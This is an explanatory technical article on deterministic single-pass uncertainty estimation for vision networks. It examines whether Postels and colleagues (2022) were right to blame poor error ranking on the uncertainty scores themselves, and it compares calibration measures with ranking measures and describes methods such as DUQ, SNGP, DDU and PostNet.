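# Calibration of deterministic uncertainty estimation on realistic vision tasks

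## The question, and what calibration means for an uncertainty score

A deterministic uncertainty method (DUM) estimates how unsure a neural network is about a prediction, using only the single forward pass, from input to output, that produces the prediction. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. In computer vision, the prediction might be the class of a photograph or the class of every pixel in a street scene. People want these estimates to help them decide which predictions to act on. For example, a hospital can send doubtful scans to a radiologist, which helps if those scans are mostly the ones the software gets wrong.

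Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared several of these methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* and found that most were poor at telling a network's wrong predictions from its right ones when the images differed from those in training. They blamed the uncertainty estimates themselves rather than the difficulty of applying the methods to large, realistic tasks. It matters whether they were right, because the two causes would need different fixes.

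### Uncertainty, and what it costs to estimate

An ordinary classifier already provides one uncertainty estimate for free. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw outputs into class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to one. The softmax entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

is zero when one class takes all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. This is the simplest baseline, and a more elaborate method has to beat it to be worth the trouble. There is room to do so, since networks often give one class nearly all the probability and are wrong anyway.

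A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) separates uncertainty that comes from the data (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from the model (epistemic). If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more photographs of the same quality will not resolve it. Epistemic uncertainty reflects limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Gruber (2024), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, illustrates the contrast with a fair die and a weather forecast. The die's next throw is uncertain even to someone who knows the odds, while the forecast is limited by gaps in data and understanding that forecasters might one day fill.

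Epistemic uncertainty should grow as inputs move away from the training data. The change can be gradual, as when fog thickens, dusk falls or a lens gets dirty. Such a difference between the training data and the data met in use is called a distribution shift. An input can also be of a different kind altogether, such as a picture of a bird given to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, regardless of whether the network's predictions are correct. For example, an OOD detector should flag the rain in a street scene even if the network labels the scene correctly, and it should let through an ordinary but ambiguous picture even if the network mislabels it.

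The two standard ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty both need several predictions for each input. A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture that start training from different random weights; Postels and colleagues used ten of them for image classification. Monte Carlo dropout keeps a single network and switches off a random selection of its units on each of several passes. With $M$ sets of class probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ in hand, from either source, the epistemic score is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

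$$u_{\text{ep}} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

This quantity approximates the mutual information between the weights and the prediction, which measures how much the ensemble members disagree. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives "cat" a probability of 1 while the other gives "dog" a probability of 1. The average is an even split with entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and each member alone has entropy 0, so the score is 0.69. If both members give an even split, the average and each member have entropy 0.69, so the score is 0. All of the uncertainty is then aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the picture.

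Repeated passes slow down prediction. On a single V100 graphics card, with small images and a ResNet-50 (a common image-recognition network), Postels and colleagues measured 0.36 milliseconds per image for a plain softmax network and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, about fourteen times as long. The DUMs they timed took between 0.35 and 0.55 milliseconds. An ensemble also has to keep all of its members in memory. DUMs save time only when the network is in use. In training, they took between 1.34 and 3.68 milliseconds per image, against 1.14 for plain softmax. Slower training is probably acceptable for a camera in a moving car, since the manufacturer trains the network once and the car then runs it continuously.

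### The argument about scaling

The realistic task in the dispute is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image a class such as road, pedestrian or sky. Postels and colleagues treat each pixel as a separate classification problem, so one image at their size of 400 by 640 pixels yields 256,000 predictions, each with its own uncertainty. The usual measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the true labelling, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

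Developers of deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs) had mostly tested them on out-of-distribution detection and on small images. Postels and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty still separates right predictions from wrong ones as the images get steadily worse, first in image classification and then in segmentation. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles generally did this better than the DUMs. Many DUMs also did worse than softmax entropy, even though Postels and colleagues class softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and therefore expected it to do badly under distribution shift.

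In their discussion section, they conclude that the poor calibration of DUMs must be inherent in this type of uncertainty estimate, and not the result of a failure to scale beyond the toy problems on which DUMs were developed. They give two reasons for thinking that DUMs do scale. Networks trained as DUMs predict about as well as ordinary networks on realistic segmentation tasks, and earlier work had shown that scores of this type do well at pixel-wise anomaly detection, the version of OOD detection that looks for strange objects within a street scene.

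There are therefore two possible explanations for why DUMs rank errors poorly. The scaling explanation is that DUMs work less well on larger data, larger models or more complex outputs. If so, a DUM should do about as well as softmax entropy on small problems and fall behind as problems grow. The estimate explanation is that the scores carry too little information about errors at any scale, in which case DUMs should fall short on small problems too. Both explanations could be partly true.

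The paper criticizes mainly one family of DUMs, those that estimate uncertainty from an input's position in feature space, the space of the network's internal representations. Such a method might measure how far the input is from training examples, or how densely they cluster around it. SNGP, a DUM that derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities instead, did better, and the paper treats it as an exception.

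The argument is weaker than its confident wording suggests. The mIoU depends only on which class the network picks for each pixel, so it would be the same if the uncertainty scores were replaced with random numbers. A good mIoU shows that training a network as a DUM does not ruin its predictions, but it does not show whether the scores still work on a larger task. Anomaly detection does use the scores. But the same paper stresses that a method can do well at OOD detection without taking the predictive model into account, whereas ranking a model's errors requires taking it into account. A score might therefore scale well for finding strange objects and badly for finding mistakes. The conclusion follows only if any failure to scale would have shown up in accuracy or anomaly detection, and the paper does not argue for that.

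The paper also has more direct, though mixed, evidence from corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, where scale can't easily explain a poor result. Every feature-based DUM does worse than softmax entropy on one of the paper's two measures of ranking, some only barely, but three do slightly better on the other. How far these results support the paper's conclusion depends on what it measured as "calibration".

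### Probabilities and how to score them

In most of the literature, calibration is a property of probabilities. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities after training, gives the usual example. Among the cases to which a calibrated binary classifier assigns a probability of 0.8, about 80% belong to the positive class. A weaker version, common for networks with many classes, requires only that the network's confidence in its predicted class match how often that prediction is correct.

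Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this weaker version. One sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ predictions, compares the average confidence with the share that is correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\big|.$$

Zero is ideal. The value depends on how one draws the bins, sometimes heavily.

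The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A standard decomposition, which *VOLTA* (2026) uses to compare training methods, splits it into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. The uncertainty term depends on the data alone. Resolution rewards forecasts that separate cases with different outcomes, and reliability is the calibration error. A good Brier score can therefore come from honest probabilities or from sharp separation, and the single number does not reveal which.

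Neither test applies to most DUMs, because they do not produce probabilities. For example, a method that models the density of the training data in feature space might return a log-density of −310, which does not correspond to any particular probability of being correct. Postels and colleagues give this as their reason for instead measuring how well the uncertainty separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

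### Ranking errors

One of their two measures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), with errors as the cases to detect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty $u$ than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}}\,N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{right}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Big).$$

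An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the same formula with unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the score was meant to detect.

The other measure starts from the lift curve. Order the predictions from most to least certain, and compute the accuracy among the most certain few, then among a few more, until all are in. Let $F(q_i)$ be the accuracy of the predictions whose uncertainty lies below the quantile $q_i$, let $F_R(q_i)$ be the accuracy that a random order would give at the same point, and let $s$ be the step between quantiles. The area under the lift curve (AULC) and its relative version (rAULC) are

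$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S} s\,\frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC of a perfect order}}.$$

Subtracting 1 gives random order a score of zero, and the division gives perfect order a score of one. Postels and colleagues introduced the division to reduce the advantage of more accurate networks. They set $s = 1/N$, so each step of the sum includes one more prediction.

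For example, suppose four predictions, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong and right. Pairing the error with each correct prediction gives three pairs. In two of them, the error has the higher uncertainty, so the AUROC is 2/3, or about 0.667.

The AULC uses the accuracy among the most certain one, two, three and four predictions, which is 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing each accuracy by 3/4, the accuracy expected at every step from a random order, gives ratios of 4/3, 4/3, 8/9 and 1. Their mean is 1.139, and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.139. A perfect order would put the error last, with accuracies of 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, ratios of 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 and 1, and an AULC of 0.25. The rAULC is 0.139 divided by 0.25, or 0.556.

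Moving the error to other places shows how differently the two measures treat it.

| Place of the single error, counting from the most certain prediction | AUROC | AULC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Third | 0.667 | 0.139 | 0.556 |
| Second | 0.333 | −0.028 | −0.111 |
| First | 0.000 | −0.361 | −1.444 |

AUROC falls by a third at each step. The rAULC falls by 0.444 at the first step and by 1.333 at the last, because an error ranked first lowers the accuracy of every group that follows. It can also fall below −1. A method that makes a few very confident mistakes can have a passable AUROC but a bad rAULC.

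The main comparison pools images from every level of corruption, including clean ones, and ranks them together. Networks make more errors on badly corrupted images, so a score that reflected only the corruption, and did not separate right predictions from wrong ones at any given level, would still get an AUROC above 0.5. If DUMs are good at detecting unfamiliar images, pooling should work in their favour, so poor results despite it count somewhat more against them. Both measures are also computed separately at each level.

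### Is ranking a relaxation of calibration?

Postels and colleagues justify the change of measure by calling the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions a relaxation of calibrated probabilities, since it does not depend on the absolute values of the scores. Strictly, a relaxation is a weaker requirement, so anything that meets the original requirement also meets the relaxed one. If that were true here, a score that failed to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions would have to be poorly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

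It does not hold, and the same four predictions show why. The table below gives them three different sets of confidences. ECE uses a single bin, and the Brier score is the simpler version that compares the confidence in the predicted class with 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

| Confidences, in the order right, right, wrong, right | ECE | Brier | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
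| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| The same numbers squared: 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 | 0.175 | 0.204 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 0.75 for every prediction | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The last row assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every prediction. Three of the four predictions are right, so this is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help find the error. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the same observation about ECE in a security setting, and Berta and colleagues use a constant forecast to show that calibration error alone can mislead. Squaring the confidences, by contrast, makes calibration worse but preserves their order. The Brier score combines calibration and ordering, and it is better for the constant, which is useless for finding the error, than for the well-ordered but miscalibrated confidences.

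(The first row also shows what bins can do. With a separate bin for each prediction, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.35.)

The claim by Postels and colleagues is partly right. If confidence equals the chance of being right at every level, then predictions with higher confidence are right more often. On a large enough sample, a calibrated score therefore has an AUROC of at least 0.5 and an rAULC of at least zero. Calibration guarantees nothing more about ranking, and all but one of the results they report for DUMs meet these minimums. Their evidence therefore shows that DUMs are worse than the baselines at ranking errors, but not that DUMs are miscalibrated in the usual sense. For most DUMs, calibration in that sense is undefined until the scores are converted into probabilities.

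Uncertainty scores are not difficult to turn into probabilities. Isotonic regression, for example, uses labelled examples to fit a rising step function from any score to the share of correct predictions. But such a conversion does not improve the ranking of predictions. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study classifiers that may decline to answer, and point out that a monotone correction does not change which predictions are accepted at a given acceptance rate. Some corrections do affect the ranking slightly. A step function creates ties, which lose information, and temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, can reorder some predictions when there are several classes. In their experiments with three network architectures on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100,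 temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the shortfall from perfect ordering largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the theoretical reason: recalibration can repair only a score's reliability, and cannot recover information lost in computing the score from the input.

This makes the 2022 finding more serious for the dispute about DUMs than its name suggests. One could correct a merely miscalibrated score with some labelled images, but a score that ranks errors poorly needs different information.

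The ranking test puts a purely epistemic score at a slight disadvantage. Networks make mistakes on ambiguous images of a familiar kind, and an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would be low on those images. Any method that measures only epistemic uncertainty should therefore fall somewhat short on this test. This cannot fully explain the shortfall of deterministic methods, though, because Postels and colleagues scored Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles by mutual information, which also leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, and those baselines still did well.

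### Which measure suits failure detection

The terminology was confused well beyond this one paper. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found four separate research fields working on failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines, and asked for an explicit test of whether a score detects failures. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly follows that advice. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports ranking quality and probability calibration as separate properties, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) evaluates confidence scores by error AUROC and the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC).

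AURC is now the main rival to AUROC. Accept predictions from the most certain downwards; coverage is the fraction accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the example the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which gives an AURC of 0.146. The rAULC turns out to be the same quantity in other units. If $e$ is the overall error rate and $\text{AURC}^*$ the value for a perfect order, a line of algebra gives

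$$\text{rAULC} = \frac{e - \text{AURC}}{e - \text{AURC}^*},$$

and with $e = 0.25$ and $\text{AURC}^* = 0.0625$ this is again 0.556. What researchers have since learned about AURC therefore applies to the results of 2022.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC puts too much weight on confident failures, an effect visible in the last row of the first table. They also warn that subtracting the AURC of a perfect order, which gives the popular "excess" AURC, does not fully remove the influence of the classifier's accuracy. Dividing, as rAULC does, is unlikely to remove it either. AUROC has a different weakness because it ignores accuracy altogether. This matters for DUMs because each method trains its own network, which makes its own errors. A difference in either measure may arise partly because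 one network's errors are easier to spot.

Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), counts accepted errors as a share of all predictions rather than of accepted predictions. In the four-prediction example, it rises in equal steps from 0.0625 when the error is ranked last to 0.25 when it is ranked first. On their benchmark of thirteen confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the methods on five of six datasets.

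The malware study keeps excess AURC, which gives confident errors more weight than AUGRC does, as its main measure because methods with equal AUROC can have different concentrations of high-confidence mistakes. It found that AUGRC ranked methods in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). The emphasis on confident mistakes seems reasonable for a car or a hospital, since nobody will check those predictions. It seems best to report AUROC with one of the risk–coverage measures, as Postels and colleagues in effect did. Comparing values across papers is riskier. For example, *VOLTA* computes excess AURC by subtracting $e(1-e)$, which is not the AURC of a perfect ranking, so at an error rate of 10% a perfect ranking would have a clearly negative excess AURC.

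Every ranking measure misses something that a user might care about. *UtilityBench* (2026), written with language models in mind, proves that two systems whose errors fall at the same ranks have the same AURC, however serious those errors are. In a street scene, AURC would count a pixel of kerb mistaken for road as heavily as a pixel of a child mistaken for road. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images of new places, shows that ranking also leaves something out in segmentation. It measures a gap under transfer of 0.136 with ordinary AURC and 0.315 with a version that scores the probabilities themselves. That version cannot be used with a DUM that outputs only densities.

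People who deploy such systems usually work at a single threshold, and some recent papers measure performance there directly. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a series of target error rates and, in preference to ECE, records how far the error among accepted answers is from each target. Gogulapati asks how many predictions one can accept with a statistical guarantee that the error rate stays below a target. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 5%, softmax entropy accepted 84.8% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. With 250 labelled images, a simple feature-distance score could not certify the target. These results come from one network and one training run, without any distribution shift, but they show that when a score ranks predictions poorly, the user has to reject more good predictions to reach the same error rate.

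*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) counts accepted OOD inputs as failures, as well as accepted misclassifications, and lets a system use two scores with separate thresholds instead of relying on one score to detect both. Under this definition, a feature-space score that ranks errors badly could still be useful alongside softmax entropy if it catches OOD inputs that the entropy misses.

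## How single-pass methods compute uncertainty

An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features, and an output layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A deterministic method must compute its uncertainty score from the features or logits of a single pass, because it has no second network or pass to compare with. Ordinary training does not make either the features or the logits reflect how unfamiliar an input is, so most of these methods change the training as well as adding a score.

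### Feature collapse

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe a problem they call feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. They illustrate it with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both usually lie within a few units of zero. The label depends on the sign of $x_1$, apart from some noise, so the best classifier uses only $x_1$. An input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ is far from every training example. But if the features retain only $x_1$, they are the same as for an ordinary input with $x_1 = 1$, and no score computed from them can distinguish the two inputs.

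We can't tell from the data alone whether a system should flag this input. A doctor would want to know about the extreme value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Any remedy for feature collapse therefore adds an assumption about which changes in the input matter, and it can reduce accuracy by making the network represent irrelevant changes. Postels and colleagues divide the remedies into those that preserve distances between inputs and those that preserve information about each input.

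### Preserving distances

The first family aims for features that satisfy the bi-Lipschitz inequality,

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2,$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. The lower bound rules out collapse, because two different inputs can never share the same features. The upper bound keeps a tiny change in the input, such as sensor noise, from moving the features far. In practice $d$ is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which Postels and colleagues consider a poor measure of how much two images differ.

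Van Amersfoort and colleagues approach this with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss of their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ):

$$\lambda \Big( \big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1 \Big)^2.$$

Here $K_c(x)$ is DUQ's score for class $c$, defined below, and the gradient measures how fast the summed scores change as the pixels change. The penalty pushes the gradient's size towards 1 from above and below. When only gradients that were too large were penalized, the network stayed certain far from the data on a two-dimensional test problem. The DUQ paper calls its explanation for this speculative, because the penalty does not affect directions at right angles to the gradient, and features could still collapse along them.

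In their main experiment, the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Because of this trade-off, choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy alone may switch the penalty off. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead chose it by how well the uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions on validation images, which is a form of error ranking. Postels and colleagues minimized the validation loss and report an optimal weight of zero for DUQ in their settings for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. If they used that weight in their main comparison, their DUQ had no protection against feature collapse.

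Spectral normalization requires less computation. It relies on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha < 1$ times the change in its input, the triangle inequality implies that each block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, and $B$ blocks multiply them by a factor between $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$. To limit $\alpha$, the training procedure estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down whenever this norm exceeds a bound $c$.

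With 16 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee still allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 65,000 or grow by a factor of about 657. Practitioners also do not keep $c$ below 1. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) sets it to 6 for an image classifier because tighter bounds hurt accuracy, and Postels and colleagues settled on 6 or 7. At these values the proof no longer gives a lower bound, but the effective $\alpha$ is unknown because other layers also rescale the signal. Liu and colleagues ask whether some other mechanism is at work. A longer version of their paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), adds that strictly preserving distances is impossible when a network compresses images into fewer dimensions, and probably undesirable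 anyway.

"Distance-aware" therefore describes what the training aims for, which the trained network may not have. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the gradient penalty in DUQ with a network whose bounds hold by construction.

### Preserving information

Methods in the second family make the features retain more information about the input than classification requires. They do this in several ways, none of which needs a distance between images.

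Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that learns to rebuild the input from the features. Contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to produce matching features for versions of the same picture and different features for different pictures. It needs very large batches of images, and the alterations have to suit the task. Entropy regularization spreads the features out, as explained below for PostNet. In invertible networks, each layer's input can be computed exactly from its output, so no information is lost before the final classification step. Postels and colleagues left invertible networks out of their experiments because they constrain the architecture and are often unstable to train.

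The families overlap because a residual network with $\alpha < 1$ is also invertible. Density models of raw images can fail to flag unfamiliar images, and Postels and colleagues expect density models on heavily regularized features to develop similar faults because those features retain more information.

### Scores from the class outputs

How well a method ranks errors depends more on how it computes its uncertainty score than on how it prevents feature collapse. Some methods compute the score from the outputs that decide the class, while others use only the density of the features.

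DUQ replaces the softmax layer with a comparison to class centres. For each class $c$, a learned matrix $W_c$ maps the features to a vector of $n$ numbers, and the method compares this vector with a centroid $e_c$:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2} \right).$$

This function, a radial basis kernel, equals 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives its uncertainty as $1 - \max_c K_c(x)$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$ for images. At that setting, an average squared difference from the centroid of 0.01 per coordinate gives an uncertainty of 0.39, and 0.04 gives 0.86.

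During training, DUQ treats each $K_c$ as a separate probability that the image belongs to class $c$, and updates each centroid as a moving average over the images of its class. Suppose a certain kind of blurry picture shows a cat half the time and a dog the other half. The loss on these pictures is smallest when both kernel values are 0.5, which makes the uncertainty 0.5, the same as the chance of a wrong prediction. DUQ's score therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and on familiar inputs it should in principle track errors. To produce these kernel values, the network has to place the two centroids close together, which van Amersfoort and colleagues observed on a simple problem with two overlapping classes.

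DUQ is hard to train on larger problems. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, but attributes it to the gradient penalty. In that paper, DUQ did train end to end after a switch to spectral normalization and careful tuning. Liu and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 to 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network. The failures therefore seem to come from fragile training rather than a limit of the score itself.

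The method of Liu and colleagues, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), starts from a defect of ordinary output layers. Such a layer multiplies the features by a weight vector for each class, so the network's confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between classes. An input far from all training data can lie far from the boundary too, and receive high confidence. A Gaussian process avoids this. It is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values, so after fitting, the variance is small near the training data and large away from it. An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row per training image, which is too expensive for large datasets. SNGP approximates it in these steps:

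1. A spectrally normalized network computes $h(x)$.
2. A fixed layer of random weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns this into $D$ random Fourier features, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(W h(x) + b)$, with $D = 1024$ in the original experiments. The inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ approximates a radial basis kernel between the two inputs, so a linear layer on top of $\phi$ behaves approximately like a Gaussian process.
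3. Learned weights $\beta_k$ give the logits, $m_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta_k$.
4. A Laplace approximation, which replaces the remaining uncertainty about $\beta_k$ with a normal distribution, gives each logit a variance, $v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$, where

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\, \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

5. The mean-field approximation divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda v(x)}$, where $v(x)$ is a variance common to all classes, and the softmax gives the probabilities.

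In the sum, each training image $x_i$ reduces the variance for inputs that resemble it, by an amount that depends on the predicted probability $p_{ik}$. Inputs unlike all training images keep a large variance, so the division shrinks their logits and makes the probabilities more even. How much the logits shrink depends on $\lambda$, which here is not the weight of DUQ's penalty. With the common value $\pi/8$, a variance of 1 divides the logits by 1.18. Postels and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 30 in classification, so the same variance divides them by 5.57.

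Liu and colleagues computed their score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from the logits with a formula known as the Dempster–Shafer metric, and Postels and colleagues used it for ranking errors as well. For $K$ classes with logits $m_k$,

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{m_k(x)}}.$$

Softmax entropy depends only on the differences between logits, while this score also depends on their overall level. The table gives three examples with ten classes.

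| Logits | Softmax entropy | Dempster–Shafer score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for one class, 0 for the other nine | 0.345 | 0.060 |
| 5 for two classes, 0 for the other eight | 0.851 | 0.032 |
| 0 for all ten | 2.303 | 0.500 |

Both scores are highest when no class has any support. But the Dempster–Shafer score is lower in the second row than in the first, even though two classes tie there with a probability of nearly one half each. A real image halfway between two classes would probably have smaller logits for both, which would raise the score again, so SNGP need not fail on ambiguous images. Still, the score suits unfamiliar inputs better than ambiguous ones. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the score but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. This complicates the description of SNGP by Postels and colleagues as the only method they tested that derives its uncertainty from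 the predictive distribution.

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE; van Amersfoort et al., 2021) also puts a Gaussian process on spectrally normalized features. It summarizes the training set with a few reference points, called inducing points, and uses softmax entropy as its uncertainty score. Postels and colleagues left DUE out of their comparison because they expected it to add little to SNGP. Comparing DUE with SNGP could have indicated how much the choice of score matters.

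### Scores from feature density

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) leaves the softmax layer in place. After training a classifier with spectral normalization, one runs the training images through it once more and computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$ of the features for each class. For a new image with features $z$, the log-density under class $c$ is

$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \mu_c)^\top S_c^{-1}(z - \mu_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det S_c - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

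where $d$ is the number of features. As Postels and colleagues describe it, the uncertainty is the negative of this value for the best-fitting class. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses the density of the whole mixture of classes.

The softmax layer still makes the prediction, and the density does not depend on that layer's weights. DDU was never meant to cover every kind of error with the density, though. Its design uses the density for epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Postels and colleagues ranked errors by the density alone, so their results for DDU concern half of the method. (The next section examines why density may miss errors.)

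The longer SNGP paper argues that such models are too computationally demanding when there are many classes. A full covariance matrix for 2,048 features, the number a standard ResNet-50 produces, has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so a thousand classes with one matrix each would need 2.1 billion. Compressing the features first reduces this number but loses some of the information they contain.

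Two other methods change how the features are trained but use much the same score. DCU first trains the features by contrastive learning, then trains on the contrastive and classification tasks together, and fits one Gaussian per class. MIR adds a decoder and a reconstruction loss to ordinary training, then fits a Gaussian mixture and uses the negative log-density under the whole mixture as its uncertainty score. Postels was also first author of the paper that introduced MIR, so the 2022 criticism includes one of his own methods.

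PostNet, short for posterior network, lets the density make the prediction as well. For each class it trains a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns a simple distribution into a flexible one and whose density one can compute exactly. The densities set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities:

$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c),$$

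where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class. The second term acts like a count of observations in favour of class $c$, and the predicted probability is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. With three classes and 5,000 images each, a density of 0.01 under one class and nearly 0 under the others gives parameters of 51, 1 and 1, and a probability of 0.96 for the first class. Far from the training data all densities vanish, the parameters are all 1, and the classes are equally probable.

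PostNet uses the largest $\alpha_c$ as its confidence. An image with parameters 51, 51 and 1 therefore gets the same confidence as one with 51, 1 and 1, even though two classes tie in the first image. The training loss also rewards high entropy in the Dirichlet distribution, which favours low densities at the training images. Since a density has to integrate to one, this spreads the features out and works against collapse. The drawback is that PostNet needs ten features or fewer to train stably, which already hurt its accuracy on CIFAR-100.

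NatPN, the natural posterior network that largely the same group proposed in 2021, uses a single flow for all classes. A separate output layer predicts the class probabilities, and the density under the flow determines how much weight those probabilities get relative to a fixed prior. The final prediction is therefore close to the output layer's near the training data and returns to the prior far from it.

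| Method | Remedy for feature collapse | Uncertainty score | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | One minus the largest kernel value | Class outputs |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Dempster–Shafer score | Class outputs |
| DUE | Spectral normalization | Softmax entropy | Class outputs |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | Negative log-density, best-fitting class | Feature density |
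| DCU | Contrastive learning | Negative log-density, best-fitting class | Feature density |
| MIR | Reconstruction | Negative log-density, whole mixture | Feature density |
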